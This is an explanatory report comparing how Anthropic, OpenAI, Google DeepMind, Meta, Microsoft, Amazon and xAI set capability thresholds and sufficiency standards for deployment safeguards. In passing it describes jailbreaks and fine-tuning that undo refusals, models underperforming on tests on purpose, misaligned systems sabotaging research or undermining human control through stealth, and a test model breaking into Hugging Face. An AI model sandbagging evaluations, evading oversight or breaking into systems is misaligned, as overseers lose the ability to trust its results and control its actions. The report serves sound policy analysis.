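# Deployment safeguards in frontier AI companies' policies and proposals: how and why developers structure them differently

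## What is a deployment safeguard, and where do developers say when one is needed?

A deployment safeguard is a measure that limits the harm an AI model can do in use. For example, a developer can train a chatbot to decline when someone asks how to grow a dangerous pathogen, and add software that blocks the answer if the training fails. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models or ones close to them, apply some safeguards to nearly everything they sell. For the most severe harms, such as biological weapons, major cyberattacks or the loss of control over an AI system, they also publish a policy on when a model needs stronger protection and what must happen before they release it outside the company. These policies are generally called safety frameworks, though each company has its own title for its policy.

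The company that writes such a policy usually also runs the tests and decides whether the model has passed. Much therefore depends on how the company words the rule and what outsiders can do about the result. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon handle both differently.

### The main kinds of safeguard

Trained refusals are part of the model itself. The developer trains the model on examples of requests it should refuse, then rewards it in further training for answering as the company wants. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include most of the large developers, cautions that this training changes how the model behaves but leaves the underlying ability in place. Later training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo the refusals. A jailbreak, which is a prompt worded to get around them, can succeed without any retraining.

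Classifiers are separate models that read what the user types and what the main model writes, and block or flag dangerous exchanges. Anthropic (2026) still hosts an October 2024 plan in which the output classifier updates its score as each fragment of the answer appears, so it doesn't have to wait for the full answer. Usage monitoring runs behind these live filters and can be slower. In the same plan, a model that is inexpensive to run scans the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a stronger model for further review.

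Identity checks and tiered access let a developer give some users more freedom than others. For example, a vaccine laboratory that has shown who it is and why it wants the model might get answers that an anonymous user would not. Account enforcement means warning a user, or restricting or closing their account, after monitoring finds abuse.

Developers layer these measures, hoping that one will stop an attack that another misses. They can also act earlier by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. The drawback is that much of the biology that would help a weapon maker also helps a vaccine researcher. The forum adds that a model may work out the missing knowledge from harmless-looking material that the filter left in.

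Deployment safeguards are distinct from security for a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Securing the weights means keeping thieves away from the files, for instance by requiring several people to authorise any access. Deployment safeguards mostly act on people who use the model through a service that the developer controls. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on their own machines without classifiers, monitoring or an account that the developer can close, so even good deployment safeguards are worth little if the weights are easy to steal. Much the same problem arises when a developer publishes the weights, which is known as an open-weight release.

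### A gate in four parts

A gate determines when a company must use its safeguards. It is a rule that a model may not move to the next stage until it meets a stated condition and someone approves the move. The next stage may be release or internal deployment, which is use by the developer's own staff or systems and can begin well before release. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own protections.

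A gate has four parts, though a framework may leave one of them vague or empty:

- The trigger is the finding that brings the gate into play. Usually it is a capability threshold, a described level of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or further analysis.
- The sufficiency standard is the test that the safeguards must pass to count as good enough.
- The decision maker is the person or body that judges whether the model has met the standard and may proceed.
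- The outsider's role is whatever the framework lets people beyond the company do, from reading a summary afterwards to stopping the release.

In its survey of how companies set thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes an "enabling capability threshold" from an "acceptable deployment threshold", which apply in sequence. Crossing the first does not count as a failure, but the model must then meet the second.

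Suppose the developer of an invented model, Heron, has a framework that calls for stronger safeguards if a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. In trials, volunteers with that background plan laboratory work far better with Heron than with a search engine, and the company's biologists conclude that Heron has reached the threshold. This conclusion triggers the stronger safeguards, so staff add a classifier for biological questions and open a separate access tier for vetted laboratories.

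Under the framework, safeguards are sufficient if a skilled attacker cannot reliably get round them. Hired testers spend two weeks trying, and on the ninth day they find a jailbreak that works almost every time. The team retrains the classifier, and in a second round the testers get only scattered, partial answers. A safety committee recommends release, and the chief executive, who makes the decision, agrees. Meanwhile, a government testing institute has had access to Heron for a week and has sent the company two objections. Heron goes on sale, since the framework requires the company to read the objections but not to act on them.

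Small changes in the rule would have changed the outcome. If the biologists had compared Heron with a rival's chatbot instead of a search engine, they might not have found that it crossed the threshold, and then there would have been no new classifier to test. If the institute had held a veto, its objections would have stopped the release.

Not every company's framework has all four parts. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, surveys the policies of twelve companies. All twelve policies included deployment safeguards, and eleven included security for the weights. Only nine had capability thresholds, and nine had conditions for halting a deployment, though not the same nine. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had both. Amazon and xAI had no conditions for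 halting development, which would mean stopping earlier and at greater expense.

METR made that count before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the current text fits the four-part scheme less neatly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has capability thresholds. But the demanding standard, a "strong argument" that a model's users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, is now a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. The company expects to meet the recommendation continuously for the first of its biological and chemical thresholds, but does not guarantee it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. In some circumstances, external reviewers (people or bodies outside the company who assess its models, safeguards or reasoning) comment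 on its Risk Reports. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, rather than with each release, to assess the risks of its models and explain its reasons for continuing.

### How developers count the risk that is left

No safeguard works every time, so a sufficiency standard has to allow for some residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what other available models already pose.

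The two measures can differ widely. Suppose that Heron, with its safeguards running, would add 2 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a serious biological attack if no comparable model existed. That is its residual risk. Now suppose that a rival already sells an equally able model with poor safeguards. Most people who would misuse Heron could use the rival's model instead, so releasing Heron might add only 1 in 100,000, which is one-twentieth of its residual risk, even though the model and its safeguards are the same.

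Developers seldom have figures like these, and the forum describes most estimates in the field as qualitative, but the choice of baseline still matters. A fixed baseline gives a clear benchmark, but it can hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. A marginal baseline adjusts to what competitors do, but the forum worries about "risk creep", in which each release becomes part of the background against which companies judge the next one, so the total risk can climb while every step looks small. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring its Risk Reports to state when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the company thinks its own contribution is modest.

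Anthropic uses "marginal" in the sense given above, for a comparison with other AI systems, while the forum also uses it for comparisons with older tools such as search engines. A company can accept the comparison with older tools but reject the one with other AI systems.

To show that the remaining risk is acceptable, a developer can write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. The safety case for Heron might start from the claim that novices cannot use it to build a weapon. Supporting claims would cover the classifier, the vetting of laboratories and how quickly the company closes new jailbreaks, with test results for each. Critics can then challenge a particular step instead of disputing the overall conclusion. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*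 (September 2026), OpenAI treats them as something to build towards, and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

### Three kinds of document

Companies write about safeguards in three kinds of document, and the same sentence carries a different weight in each.

Safety frameworks are voluntary, so the developer chooses which harms to cover, defines its own terms and can revise the text. Compliance documents, by contrast, are written to address particular laws. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and with the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. According to the document, OpenAI's voluntary framework overlaps with it but may define catastrophic risk differently, and does not depend on the computing-power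 thresholds that determine which models the law covers. Anthropic likewise uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain meaning of the words in its own policy and deals with statutory definitions elsewhere.

Proposals to governments describe what everyone should be required to do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, for example, urges governments to require developers, and the firms that host or serve their models, to secure the systems they control. A proposal binds nobody, including whoever wrote it, until a legislature acts on it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), lists his principles for legislation and Anthropic's voluntary actions under separate headings. Anthropic's policy puts the company's own plans and its recommendations for the industry side by side in one table. The company expressly declines to promise that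 it will follow the industry recommendations, but a reader who confuses the columns could mistake them for commitments.

### From the first policy to the current ones

METR proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first on 19 September of that year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original version as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk below acceptable levels. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its own framework on 17 May 2024. Later that month, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies made a voluntary commitment to publish protocols for evaluating and mitigating severe risks from their models. Four more companies joined afterwards. Shortly before the next summit, in Paris, OpenAI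 (2025) cited its framework as part of its progress on the Seoul commitments.

The leading developers have since rewritten their policies, some of them several times. Anthropic's second version, in October 2024, replaced detailed lists of controls with descriptions of what the safeguards should achieve. Its third, in February 2026, separated what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections might set the pace. OpenAI issued its second version in April 2025 and said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting it. By then, it had concluded that its Astra model might have reached the framework's critical level for cyber capability, and another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Outside organisations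 are to take part in the revision, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still classified the model under the existing framework.

Anthropic (2026) listed version 3.4 as its current policy on 2 December 2026. In July 2026, the latest version on Google DeepMind's online list was 3.1. OpenAI has said it is replacing the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. For Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, the table uses the titles in METR's December 2025 survey, which doesn't give version numbers for them.

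| Developer | Safety framework | Version and date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Version 2, 15 April 2025; rewrite announced 18 August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | As listed in December 2025 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | As listed in December 2025 |
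| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | As listed in December 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | As listed in December 2025 |

Microsoft's title is also the title of OpenAI's compliance document. Microsoft's is a safety framework and the counterpart of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

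## What level of capability triggers a safeguard?

Most safety frameworks start from the same three dangers: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. These were the most common in the twelve frameworks METR compared in December 2025. The seven large developers compared here had capability thresholds, as did two smaller ones, Magic and G42. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA published frameworks without such thresholds.

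Thresholds are also becoming a legal matter. Under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, a large developer must publish how it defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. The clauses that METR quotes let the developer choose the level.

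### Which dangers have a threshold

The table uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, version 2 of OpenAI's and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's. For the other four companies, it relies on METR's December 2025 survey, and "covered" means only that the company names the danger.

| Developer | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyberattack | Automated AI research | Misalignment or loss of control | Manipulation |
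|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Non-novel weapons; novel weapons | None | One threshold, with two tests | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | None |
| OpenAI | High; Critical | High; Critical | High; Critical | Under research, no threshold | None |
| Google DeepMind | Tracked level; Critical level | Critical level | Two Critical levels | Tracked level | Critical level, exploratory |
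| Meta | Three outcomes | Covered | None | None | None |
| Microsoft | Low to critical, in four levels | Covered | Covered, under advanced autonomy | Not listed separately | None |
| Amazon | Covered | Covered | Covered | None | None |
| xAI | Covered, as malicious use | Covered, as malicious use | None | Covered | None |

OpenAI and Google use "Critical" differently. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and its Critical level if it opens a new route. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a Critical Capability Level is the minimum ability a model would need to cause severe harm without added protections, so it is often closer to OpenAI's High than to its Critical. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels for abilities that could cause significant but not severe harm.

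The most conspicuous gap is the lack of a cyberattack threshold in Anthropic's row. METR listed cyber operations among the areas covered by version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but the company's current table of thresholds leaves them out. Anthropic does act on cyber risk in other ways. *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* extends the company's protections to new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. In November 2026, Anthropic also delayed a model by six weeks to strengthen its protections against hacking, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The policy allows for this, since Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the policy doesn't list. But without a published threshold for hacking ability, outsiders can't cite one to argue that a delay was due, or that one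 should have happened and didn't.

Some developers have also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from their thresholds. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy grouped them with chemical and biological weapons, but the company's current thresholds mention only the latter two. OpenAI moved them to a list of research topics in 2025, reasoning that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, that fissile material is hard to get and that nobody can study the subject fully outside a classified setting. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon still treat all four kinds of weapon as one domain.

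### Chemical and biological weapons

The companies' definitions are easiest to compare in this domain because most specify who receives the help and what that person could then do.

Anthropic's lower threshold applies to models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI's High level is similar, and applies when a model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" (help they would not otherwise have had) to novices, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and so enables them to create known threats. Google DeepMind defines the attackers by their resources instead of their training. Its Critical level applies when a model's help to actors with low to medium resources adds to the expected harm at a severe scale.

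Anthropic's upper threshold concerns new weapons. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a specialist with skills that only a few hundred people in the world have, and take a weapon from design to use. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and a weapon whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. It rewrote this threshold in May 2026 to more closely match the scenario it fears.

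A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle for a biological threat without human intervention once someone connects it to the right equipment. The second criterion includes known agents that are already regulated, so a model that could make one entirely by itself would be Critical for OpenAI, but Anthropic's upper threshold would not obviously cover it.

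Microsoft, as quoted by METR, rates a model as critical if it "significantly lowers the barriers" for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known weapon. OpenAI would normally rate that ability as High, so someone who compared only the labels would wrongly conclude that Microsoft's model was more capable.

The definitions also vary in what they compare the model with. OpenAI compares it with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. For new weapons, Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023. These baselines are all fixed, so a rival's release does not change them. Meta asks how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. On a plain reading, a model that only matched what attackers could already get elsewhere might never cross Meta's threshold.

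### Cyberattack

OpenAI gives the fullest definition. It rates a model High if the model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI says that its Astra model has reached this level.

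Google DeepMind defines a single Critical level in one sentence, as enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to add to the expected harm at a severe scale. This definition covers far more situations than OpenAI's, but it is vague about what the model must be able to do. Two informed people could examine the same hacking tests and disagree about whether the results indicated harm at a "severe scale".

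### Automated AI research

Developers worry about research automation because faster progress could bring every other danger sooner. The three companies with detailed thresholds measure it in different ways, but for this capability their numbers can be compared at least roughly.

Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or the company expects it to, provided that automation is plausibly responsible for much of the change and further acceleration is likely if the trend continues.

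Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that pace would therefore bring an 81-fold gain in one year (9 × 9), rather than an 18-fold one. The company compares this with both the pace it would have expected and the fastest pace it saw sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to the research.

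In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools only made up for a slowdown in progress from other sources, leaving the overall pace unchanged. This applies even though AI would then be speeding up research a great deal compared with a world without it. Anthropic wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize". Because the threshold includes the words "or expect", Anthropic could determine in November 2026 that it had met the threshold on the basis of expected models, as Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, although it did not think its newest released model had met it.

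OpenAI's Critical level requires either an AI research scientist of superhuman ability or a much larger acceleration than Anthropic's threshold does. To meet the acceleration test, the company must produce a generation's worth of improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep this up for several months. OpenAI's example is compressing the step from its o1 model to o3 into four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the old pace. A company working three times as fast as before could therefore meet Anthropic's threshold for pace but fall well short of OpenAI's, although the comparison is loose because the two companies start from different baselines. OpenAI's High level comes much earlier, when a model is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

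Google DeepMind has one level for AI that has substantially accelerated progress over historical rates, but gives no figure. The other level applies when a model could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. A model that could do all that work at triple the cost would meet Anthropic's test of replacement, but Google DeepMind could reasonably conclude that the model had not reached this second level.

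### Misaligned systems and manipulation

Anthropic's threshold for misalignment, where a system pursues aims its developer did not intend, depends on how people use the model as well as on what it can do. It covers AI systems that are heavily relied on, have extensive access to sensitive assets, and have at least a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. The same model might be below the threshold in an isolated test and above it once the company lets it help train its successor. Anthropic therefore expects AI companies themselves to be the main setting where systems meet the threshold in the near term.

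Google DeepMind's Tracked level applies when a model's situational awareness and stealth together could let it significantly undermine human control. Situational awareness means discovering and using facts about where and how the model is running, and stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no separate threshold of this kind. OpenAI studies long periods of independent action, deliberate underperformance in tests, self-replication and the undermining of safeguards as research categories. These can still matter once a model reaches High or Critical capability in another domain, when OpenAI calls for a report on safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI's compliance document does set out three tiers for loss of control, but the company describes them as exploratory except where they concern self-improvement.

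Manipulation has almost disappeared as a trigger. OpenAI removed persuasion from its voluntary framework in 2025 and now handles it through usage rules and monitoring. Its compliance document lists harmful manipulation but sets no tiers for it, because the company thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Google DeepMind keeps a Critical level, which it labels exploratory, for models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts.

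### Capability, outcome, score or computing power

Most of these triggers describe abilities. The descriptions can stay in use when particular tests are replaced, but someone has to judge whether the evidence shows "significant" or "meaningful" help. OpenAI narrows this judgment by setting an indicative score for each automated test in advance. A model that reaches the score may have crossed the threshold, and an internal panel then weighs the result with other evidence. The panel can also request slower studies, such as laboratory trials. Microsoft deliberately chose qualitative thresholds because they leave flexibility while assessment methods are still developing.

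Meta starts with catastrophic outcomes and works backwards. For chemical and biological weapons it lists three: the spread of known medium-impact weapons to people with low or moderate skill, the spread of high-impact biological weapons to highly skilled groups, and the development of high-impact weapons with new capabilities. Each outcome has scenarios that describe what attackers would need to accomplish. Meta's staff must then judge how the model would affect the whole chain of events, including whether the attackers could have succeeded without it. This is harder than judging the model's abilities alone, and the answer may change as other tools improve.

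A threshold can also depend on an outcome that has already happened. Google DeepMind's acceleration level refers to progress that has sped up, and OpenAI calls its fivefold acceleration test a "lagging indicator". Such evidence is harder to dispute than a forecast, but it comes after the change that the safeguards were meant to precede. OpenAI pairs the test with a leading indicator, which helps address this delay and may have been included for that reason.

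xAI puts more weight on benchmark scores. METR noted that xAI and Magic relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most of the companies in its survey. Once a company has chosen a test and a pass mark, the result leaves little to argue about. But the choice itself involves a good deal of judgement, and so does the response, since xAI describes its thresholds and metrics as ones it "may utilize". A model could also underperform on purpose. OpenAI's answer to that possibility is to find a way of drawing out the hidden ability or to assume a cautious upper estimate of it. Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance in October 2024, having concluded that they might miss new risks or turn out stricter than the threshold they stood for.

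Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, leaves the least room for judgement. A developer can estimate it before training begins, without any theory about biology or hacking. OpenAI relies on it only in the document it wrote for compliance. Anthropic's 2024 policy used a related measure, effective compute, which also accounts for better algorithms, to decide when to test again. It called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of improvements made following the main training run.

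Training compute doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous a model is, though. A company can make a small model unexpectedly capable by training it on a larger model's outputs, or improve an existing model with modest further training. A rule based only on the size of the training run could miss both cases. OpenAI's voluntary framework covers them if the jump in capability is significant.

### When uncertainty counts as crossing

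Tests often fail to show whether a model has reached a capability threshold. A company that waits for proof before applying safeguards will treat an uncertain result as though the model were below the threshold. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, a company applies the safeguards unless it can show that the model is below the threshold.

OpenAI says in its compliance document that it has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence. The document does not commit the company to doing this every time.

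This is partly because of how the tests work. If Heron, the invented model from the earlier example, cannot answer routine laboratory questions, its developer can be fairly sure that it won't guide a novice through making a weapon. If it answers every question, the developer learns less, because a person might still fail in the laboratory with Heron's help. OpenAI says that some of its own evaluations can help rule out a capability, but that passing them does not prove the model has it. As models pass more of the simple tests, the rule is likely to apply to more of them before anyone has shown that they are dangerous. Legitimate biologists are among those affected when a filter designed for a dangerous model blocks their work with one that turns out to be harmless.

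Google builds the rule into the definition of its Tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches that level when Google "cannot rule out" that, without additional protections, the model would significantly undermine human control. For its Critical levels, the company instead uses alert thresholds, which are meant to warn that a model may reach the level before its next full assessment. An alert leads to closer analysis and a response plan. The plan may be to add safeguards, or to raise the alert threshold if the model still seems far from the Critical level and the risk remains acceptable.

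Anthropic's 2024 policy required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, so uncertainty counted in favor of safeguards. The current version drops this general rule and instead requires the company to explain in its Risk Reports whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds. Plausibility is still enough for some thresholds, such as when a misaligned system could plausibly carry out catastrophic sabotage, or when automation plausibly explains much of the faster progress in research.

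A company can also prepare safeguards before it reaches a finding about a model's capabilities. *OpenAI* (Coulton, 2025), a short Bloomberg report, described the company as planning on the assumption that new models could pose a high risk. This gives staff time to build the safeguards, but it doesn't mean the company has classified a model as high risk.

### Training, internal deployment or release

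A capability threshold protects people only if it is tied to something the company is about to do. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* of 18 November 2026, describes how the company handles three stages. During research, the model trains and runs in isolated environments, and OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment training alone to prevent harm. Internal deployment begins when staff use the model for ordinary work outside that isolation. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk, since the model may then have access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. External deployment brings in many more users, some of whom will try to misuse the model.

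To move from one stage to the next, a model must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. In the newspaper's account, the move itself calls for the review, whether or not anyone has found the model to be High or Critical. OpenAI thus has a second kind of trigger alongside its capability thresholds. Those thresholds take effect at different points, as do Google DeepMind's:

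| Threshold | During development | Before internal deployment | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High, biological and chemical | Security for the weights | No further misuse safeguards | Safeguards against misuse |
| OpenAI: High, cyber | Security for the weights | Safeguards against misalignment, if use is large-scale | Safeguards against misuse |
| OpenAI: High, self-improvement | Security for the weights | None specific to this threshold | None specific to this threshold |
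| OpenAI: Critical, any domain | Safeguards and security; a halt until OpenAI has specified the standard | Safeguards already in place | Safeguards already in place |
| Google DeepMind: weapons, cyber and manipulation | Adequate security for the weights | No deployment safeguards | Deployment safeguards |
| Google DeepMind: AI research and stealth | Adequate security for the weights | Deployment safeguards, if use is high-risk | Deployment safeguards |

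The pattern follows from who could do the harm. A terrorist can't use a biological model that only employees can reach, provided the weights are secure, and Google DeepMind considers background checks and access restrictions enough to manage the risk from its own staff. But a model that might sabotage research could do so from its first day inside the company, so both companies apply some safeguards to internal use when the danger comes from the model itself.

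Anthropic's thresholds have no such timetable, but some require it to publish an analysis. It has 30 days to do so after determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has already analysed publicly. The threshold for automated research also defines which models count as "highly capable". Crossing it can trigger external review and promises to delay development that depend on what competitors are doing. Meta stops development if a model reaches the critical level and cannot be made safer.

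OpenAI's rules are unusually unsettled. In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, the company said it expected to update the text before any of its models reached Critical. The Next Web reported that a rewrite was under way after the Hugging Face breach, but on 1 September 2026 OpenAI placed Astra at Critical under the existing text. Four weeks later, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and said it was working on a framework to codify its practices. The documentation requirement would apply to training for every frontier model, including those below Critical. The November account describes such practices in more detail, but the published definitions of High and Critical are still those of April 2025.

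### One model under seven frameworks

Suppose Heron's developer has finished testing and nobody disputes the results. The model gives people with an undergraduate science degree significant help in making and using a known biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It gives little help to specialists who want to create a new one, and it can't run a laboratory by itself.

Heron would cross Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons, whose wording fits it almost exactly. Anthropic plans to give such models at least its existing protections, including classifiers and controlled exemptions for trusted users. OpenAI would rate Heron High, assuming its help went beyond what 2021 tools could offer. OpenAI would then have to secure the weights during development and add safeguards against misuse before release. This threshold would let staff use the model without the misuse safeguards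 in the meantime, although OpenAI says in its November account that it now applies the same classifiers for biological and cyber misuse internally as it does for the public.

Google DeepMind would first have to estimate the scale of the harm. If Heron would add to expected harm at a severe scale, it would reach the Critical level for these weapons, and the company would need a safety case before releasing it widely. If the likely harm were significant but not severe, Heron would reach only the Tracked level, and the company would still assess the remaining risk but would not need a safety case. Neither level would require deployment safeguards for internal use.

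Microsoft would probably rate Heron as high, because its definition of that level includes meaningfully helping a "medium-skilled actor", such as someone with a STEM education, to develop and deliver a known weapon. The rating might rise to critical if people without that education could benefit as much. Amazon's general wording suggests the same outcome as Anthropic's, because the development team would apply appropriate safeguards if Amazon's evaluations showed that Heron had crossed a Critical Capability Threshold for weapons.

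Meta would assess how much Heron contributed to the scenarios under its first outcome, the spread of known medium-impact weapons to people with low or moderate skill. If Heron uniquely enabled one of those scenarios, Meta could rate it critical and would then have to stop development if it could not reduce the risk. If Heron only made a scenario easier to carry out, Meta would rate it high or moderate, depending on how much it helped. A rival's equally capable chatbot might therefore lower Heron's rating at Meta, but Heron's capability level at OpenAI and Google DeepMind would stay the same because they use fixed baselines.

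The same facts would not be enough for xAI to classify the model. The company would need Heron's scores on its chosen benchmarks, and a model that helped novices in a laboratory could score above or below a numerical threshold, depending on how well the questions measured that kind of help.

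## How good must the safeguards be before release?

A developer that decides a model needs safeguards must also decide how well they have to work. None of these companies requires the safeguards to be perfect. OpenAI and Google DeepMind judge whether the remaining risk is small enough, and Anthropic recommends making a strong argument that it is. Meta ranks the remaining risk on a scale, and xAI sets a percentage.

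In the table, a standard binds a company if the company has promised in its own policy to meet that standard. The rows for Meta and xAI describe their frameworks from February 2025 and August 2025, respectively.

| Developer | The safeguards are good enough when | Does this bind the company? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | They "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Yes, with an exception if a rival releases a similar model with weaker protection |
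| Google DeepMind | The residual risk is acceptable, with a safety case at Critical levels | Yes, but "acceptable" is Google's own judgement |
| Anthropic | A strong argument shows that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely | Only in certain situations that depend on what competitors are doing; otherwise a recommendation for the industry |
| Meta | The residual risk is moderate or lower | Yes |
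| xAI | The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries | Yes, as its criterion for accepting risk |

### Sufficient, acceptable or strongly argued

OpenAI defines severe harm as an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It doesn't say how unlikely such harm must be for the safeguards to count as sufficient, but it sets out a procedure. Staff list the plausible ways a particular release could lead to the harm and choose safeguards for each. They also decide how to measure each safeguard and what result it must achieve. The findings go into a Safeguards Report, along with an assessment of the residual risk and any notable limitations. An internal panel can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose different conditions.

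Before 2025, OpenAI checked its safeguards by rerunning the dangerous-capability tests on the model with the safeguards in place. It now calls that approach flawed. A low score might only have shown that the model refused the test questions, which is weak evidence of how a determined attacker would fare.

OpenAI may lower its requirements if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

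Google asks whether its safeguards have reduced the added likelihood of harm to an acceptable level. It can consider how well the safeguards work, how many people will have access, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what rivals already offer. If a rival's equally capable model has weaker protections, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. Google's rules for accepting risk don't set OpenAI's conditions for reaching that conclusion. For models that could automate AI research, the factors don't include what rivals offer, probably because another company's weak safeguards don't make Google's model safer to use internally. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis" and aims for safeguards proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation".

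Anthropic recommends a stricter standard at higher capability thresholds. For known chemical and biological weapons, a developer's argument that its safeguards are adequate has to cover threats from individuals and fairly small teams. For new weapons it has to cover well-resourced groups, and for automated AI research it extends to teams backed by leading states and to malicious employees with the highest level of access. For known weapons, the safeguards should be difficult to "reliably, sustainably circumvent", so one successful jailbreak would not disprove the argument if the developer could find and fix it quickly.

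Anthropic's own plans are more modest than its recommendations. For known weapons, it plans to maintain or improve its "ASL-3 protections", a label from the safety levels in its earlier policies. These protections include classifiers, vetted exemptions, outside testing and security controls. For new weapons, it plans protections at least as strong across a wider range of uses, but it recommends that even a well-funded team should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. Anthropic could therefore carry out its plan in full and still fall short of the standard it recommends. In its Risk Reports, it must discuss, where relevant, whether it believes it is meeting that standard.

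The recommendation can become a commitment, depending on what competitors do. If Anthropic has a model that crosses its research-automation threshold, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will require the strong argument and delay development and deployment as needed. This commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic has also made commitments, meant to keep it in line with the recommendations, for cases where it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them.

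Meta uses the same scale to classify a model and to judge its safeguards. A model rated high stays inside the company, with limited access, until mitigations bring the rating down to moderate. Heron, the invented model from earlier examples, might be rated high without its biology classifier and moderate with it. Using one scale makes it easy to see what the safeguards have to achieve, but Meta's staff still have to judge how much the model would help an attacker.

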